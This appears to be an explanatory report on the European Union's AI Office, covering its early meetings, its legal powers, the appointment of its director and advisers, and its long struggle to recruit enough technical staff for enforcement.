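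Sources disagree about whether this was the Board's first meeting, because the Act was not yet in force and the Board did not legally exist. Agence Europe's *AI Board holds first orientation meeting* calls it "preparatory". The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024) calls the session of 10 September 2024 the first official one. By the Commission's count, which starts from that date, the Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026.

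The Office also had to prepare guidelines on the definition of an AI system and on the banned practices, due six months after the Act entered into force. They came out in the first week of February 2025, just after the bans began to apply, so companies had to decide without the guidelines whether their products were legal.

The code of practice for general-purpose models was due three months later. Providers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act, so whoever wrote it would greatly influence what the law means in practice. In the summer of 2024, seven members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum wrote to the Office objecting to its plan to involve only model providers at first. They feared that the companies would define their own obligations.

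The Office opened up the drafting process. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September, and independent experts chaired the drafting groups. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. The wider consultation probably added some delay, but a code written mainly by the companies it covers would have had little credibility.

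### How the Office has changed

The AI Office has largely kept its May 2024 structure. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* shows that within about a year it had added a sixth unit, for AI in health and life sciences. The European Commission's *European AI Office* still lists the original five units and two advisers, along with the new unit. Only two of the six units are mainly responsible for enforcement.

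The Office's legal powers have changed much more. The Digital Omnibus on AI widened the range of AI systems that the Office supervises. Its official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets out the Office's powers over them. The Office's officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. The Office can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

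These inspection powers apply to AI systems, and the Act's chapter on models contains no equivalent. The Office can therefore search a company's Paris premises to investigate its chatbot, but has no explicit right to search them to investigate the underlying model. The difference may matter little in practice, because the largest developers do most of their work outside the EU, where the Office has no right of entry.

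Governments also limited the Office during the negotiations. An early draft would have required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion that a company was breaking the rules. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the member states had made this optional, and the final law uses the word "may". A regulator needs some freedom to choose its cases, but this discretion also makes it easier for the Commission to drop one that is politically inconvenient. As a partial safeguard, if a national authority asks the Office to act against a company, the Office must respond within four months and give reasons if it declines.

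The amendments also allow the Office to support companies by running an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms. The Office can therefore advise and investigate the same company.

The 2026 law requires that the Office have "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". It therefore guarantees no particular sum, and the Office still depends on the Commission and the annual EU budget for its resources.

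## Who was chosen to run the AI Office, and was it adequately staffed?

The Commission named Lucilla Sioli head of the AI Office on 29 May 2024. She already ran the directorate that became the Office. Less than a week before the appointment, EU officials were still telling journalists that a decision might have to wait until after the summer.

### An appointment from within

In March the Commission planned to start looking for a head only after the Act's final adoption, probably in May. Kroet's *Commission to look for head of AI Office only when law* quoted a spokesperson who said that two existing policy units would do the Office's work until then, under their current managers. The Commission would follow its usual procedures for management posts. Two names were already circulating: Sioli and Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian liberal who had co-led Parliament's work on the Act.

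Three members of Parliament, from the Greens, the liberals and the centre-right, wanted a more open process. On 11 April, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024), in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, asked the Commission how it would choose the director, how it would attract strong international candidates, and whether the candidates would appear at public hearings before Parliament. They wanted "an international expert in the field" who understood both the technology and its governance and could withstand "unprecedented lobbying efforts".

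The Commission had three weeks to reply to a priority question of this kind. By late May the deadline had passed without an answer, according to *Digital Policy Update*, a newsletter from the consultancy Publyon. Hearings were hardly possible by then anyway, because members were campaigning for re-election.

Tudorache was not standing for re-election, which fed the speculation about him, but he had not confirmed any plans. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) noted in mid-May that Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, would not discuss the selection. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* described the Office as understaffed and leaderless, although the Commission had already identified 64 pieces of work for it.

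On 23 May Kroet reported that the choice might not come until after the summer, because the commissioners first had to approve the reorganisation and the European elections were two weeks away. Sioli had been more optimistic, telling a business conference on 15 May to expect an official communication "in the next couple of weeks". It came on 29 May.

The Commission had probably chosen Sioli well before the announcement. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024), from May, already lists the employer as "Directorate A – AI Office", with Kilian Gross, one of Sioli's heads of unit, as the contact. Once the Commission had decided to convert an existing directorate, its director was the obvious candidate. The Commission had also said it would look for candidates after the Act appeared in the Official Journal, which was six weeks after Sioli's appointment.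 The open search the three members had in mind seems never to have happened.

### An official or an outside expert?

Sioli is an economist with doctorates from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, and has worked for the Commission since 1997. According to ISES Global's speaker biography, *Lucilla Sioli*, she was the director responsible for AI and semiconductor policy, including the AI Act and the Chips Act, the EU's law to support chip production. Her directorate also funded research in robotics, microelectronics and AI.

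Gross became head of the regulation and compliance unit. He knew the law at least as well as she did, since his previous unit had drafted the Commission's proposal and followed the negotiations until the Act's adoption, according to IAPP's *Kilian Gross*. On 17 June, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) named three more heads of unit: Cécile Huet (AI and robotics), Martin Bailey (AI for societal good) and Małgorzata Nikowska (innovation and policy coordination). The positions of head of AI safety and lead scientific adviser were still vacant, and an internal source did not expect the Commission to fill them before the summer.

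There was a good case for having an experienced official lead the Office. Its first year was largely preparatory work and hiring dozens of people under the Commission's personnel rules, and an outside scientist would have spent months learning how the Commission works.

Sioli met the three members' requirements on governance and coordination, but her training was not in AI. Tudorache, the other name in circulation, was a former judge and would not have met the technical requirement either.

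The case for an outside expert rests on the Office's later work. The head of the Office has to judge whether a company's account of its own model is credible, and the company employs far more specialists than the Office does. Officials who helped to write a law may also be slow to see its faults, and they depend on the Commission for their next job. On balance, an insider was a reasonable choice for 2024, provided someone close to her could supply the technical judgement. The two vacancies were therefore more serious than unfilled posts usually are.

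### The missing scientists

A little over 100 days after the Office's launch, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. In it, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the Commission should not fill the adviser post from its own staff. They thought it very unlikely that a highly qualified AI scientist already worked in the EU institutions. Their main concern was recruitment, since the adviser would influence whom the Office hired and good researchers would be reluctant to join without a well-qualified leader.

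Petropoulos and Reddel pointed to Britain and the United States, whose governments had set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Both institutes had recruited from leading AI companies. Within months, the American institute had made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety. If Commission rules prevented such hires, Petropoulos and Reddel suggested, the Office might have to confine itself to regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new institution.

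The Commission first looked internally for a lead scientific adviser on AI, as the headline of MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* indicates. It then advertised the post in November and December 2024 and received "dozens of applications". In May 2025 it had still not appointed anyone, and it told Kroet for *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it would prefer a European.

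That preference followed a dispute in 2023, when the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist and she withdrew after criticism from President Macron of France and others. EU rules let the institutions employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, so the obstacle to hiring them was at least partly political.

The head of the safety unit was appointed first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, first reported the appointment on 19 December 2025, 18 months after the new structure took effect. By then the duties of model providers had applied for more than four months. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, so the unit that tests models is also led by a policy specialist.

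The adviser came later still, in 2026. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the choice as the EU was starting to enforce key parts of the Act. Abate, an Oxford professor, works on verification, which uses mathematical methods to check that a system behaves as its designers intend. Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for a scientist from outside the institutions, and his appointment met that request about two years after the Commission announced the post.

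Their prediction about recruitment was only partly right. The safety unit attracted strong researchers while both posts were empty. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an autumn 2025 article in Transformer, reports that the unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and that others joined from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. But at least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. A permanent head would also have given the unit more influence inside the Commission while the code of practice was being drafted.

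Gross, one of the original managers, has also left the Office. He had become its deputy director before the Commission named him director for enabling and emerging technologies in November 2025, as MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reported. He now oversees supercomputing, quantum technology and chips. He was the official who knew the Act's drafting best, and he left less than a year before enforcement began.

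Sioli has stayed as director of the AI Office. IHI, an EU health research partnership, describes her in its biography *Lucilla Sioli* as the Office's director and as responsible for its Apply AI strategy, which dates from October 2025.

### Did the Office open with 140 people?

On the day of the announcement, Kroet reported that the AI Office would employ 140 people in total but still had to recruit some 80 of them, which leaves about 60 already in place. The law firm Akin was therefore wrong to write in *EU Opens AI Office to Support Implementation of the AI Act* (2024) that the Office "opened with a team of 140 professionals".

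The confusion probably started with the Commission. Commissioner Breton spoke that day of the Office "and its 140 talented women and men", in a statement reproduced in BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. Anyone who read only that sentence would have thought the 140 were already working there.

The AI Office's first call for staff, for technology specialists and administrative assistants, closed on 27 March 2024. Sioli said in May that the Office had received more than 500 applications, many from young people. The job advertisement had suggested that recruits might start in the autumn, but in December the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described the March recruitment as still under way. Six months after the Office's launch, the same notice opened the search for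 legal and policy officers for the permanent teams.

The Commission could find staff more quickly by borrowing them. On 14 May 2024 its personnel department wrote to the member states' ambassadors asking for 20 seconded national experts, whom national administrations lend to the Commission for a limited time (Charalambous, 2024). Their home administration normally continues to employ and pay them, while the Commission covers an allowance. The 20 posts were for six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists, for one year with possible extensions of up to four years. Candidates could apply only through their governments, by 25 July.

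Experts seconded by national governments cost little and know the national authorities with which the Office has to work, but they take what they have learned with them when they go home. Governments with an AI industry to protect also have an interest in whom they send, although seconded experts must work only for the Commission during the posting.

### Pay, passports and slow procedures

Transformer found that the Office's later job advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. This is good pay for a researcher at a European university, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year, and the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to compete.

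Money was one problem, but hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits generally had to be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said there were few AI experts with the right passport, and many of them preferred to live in the United States, London or Paris.

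Looser rules have helped Britain's AI Security Institute recruit. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It started with £100 million, over twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. The comparison somewhat favours the institute, which has no law to enforce and can devote itself to studying advanced models. But this difference makes the EU's position look worse, because the AI Office has to do similar technical work and then defend its conclusions against company lawyers.

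### Two years to reach 140

The Office had 100 staff in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year. But a few weeks later Virkkunen (2025), the commissioner in charge, wrote in *Answer for question E-001868/25* that the Commission aimed for 202 full-time equivalents by the same date. That autumn the Office had more than 125 people and wanted 35 more by December.

It missed these targets. In 2026, before enforcement began in August, Virkkunen told a Polish member of Parliament that the Office employed "more than 140 staff members", including over 40 in the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office therefore took about two years to reach the size that Breton had described as if it already existed.

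Much of the press coverage in the summer of 2026 used a smaller number. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, a few days before its powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times figure of about 40 for the safety unit in the autumn. The small differences may come from arrivals and departures or from who counts as staff. These figures don't cover the whole Office, or even all of its enforcement staff, because the lawyers in the regulation and compliance unit also work on cases.

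Even so, the team is small for the job. The requests for information of August 2026 went to dozens of companies, and the team has to read the answers. Around 40 people can examine a few models closely, but they can hardly check every model above the compute threshold regularly while also developing tests and investigating incidents. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders, predicts that enforcement will depend on complaints for now. It also reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise enforcement staff to 160 by 2030.

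By the end of 2024, Axel Voss, one of the three members who had asked about the director that April, was already calling for more than that, with at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. In autumn 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. More staff would help the Office find out what had happened, but they would not settle whether the Act covers accidents during testing.

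The Commission has accepted that it needs more people. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 31 July 2026, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That month the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts during 2027, which may be largely the same positions. The technical roles include specialists in model testing, the security of model weights, and loss of control over AI.

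The terms present several of the same difficulties as before. Applicants must be EU citizens and pass the Commission's standard selection tests. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six, which is a weak offer to an engineer with a permanent job at an AI company. The posts also depend on the 2027 budget and on negotiations over the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.
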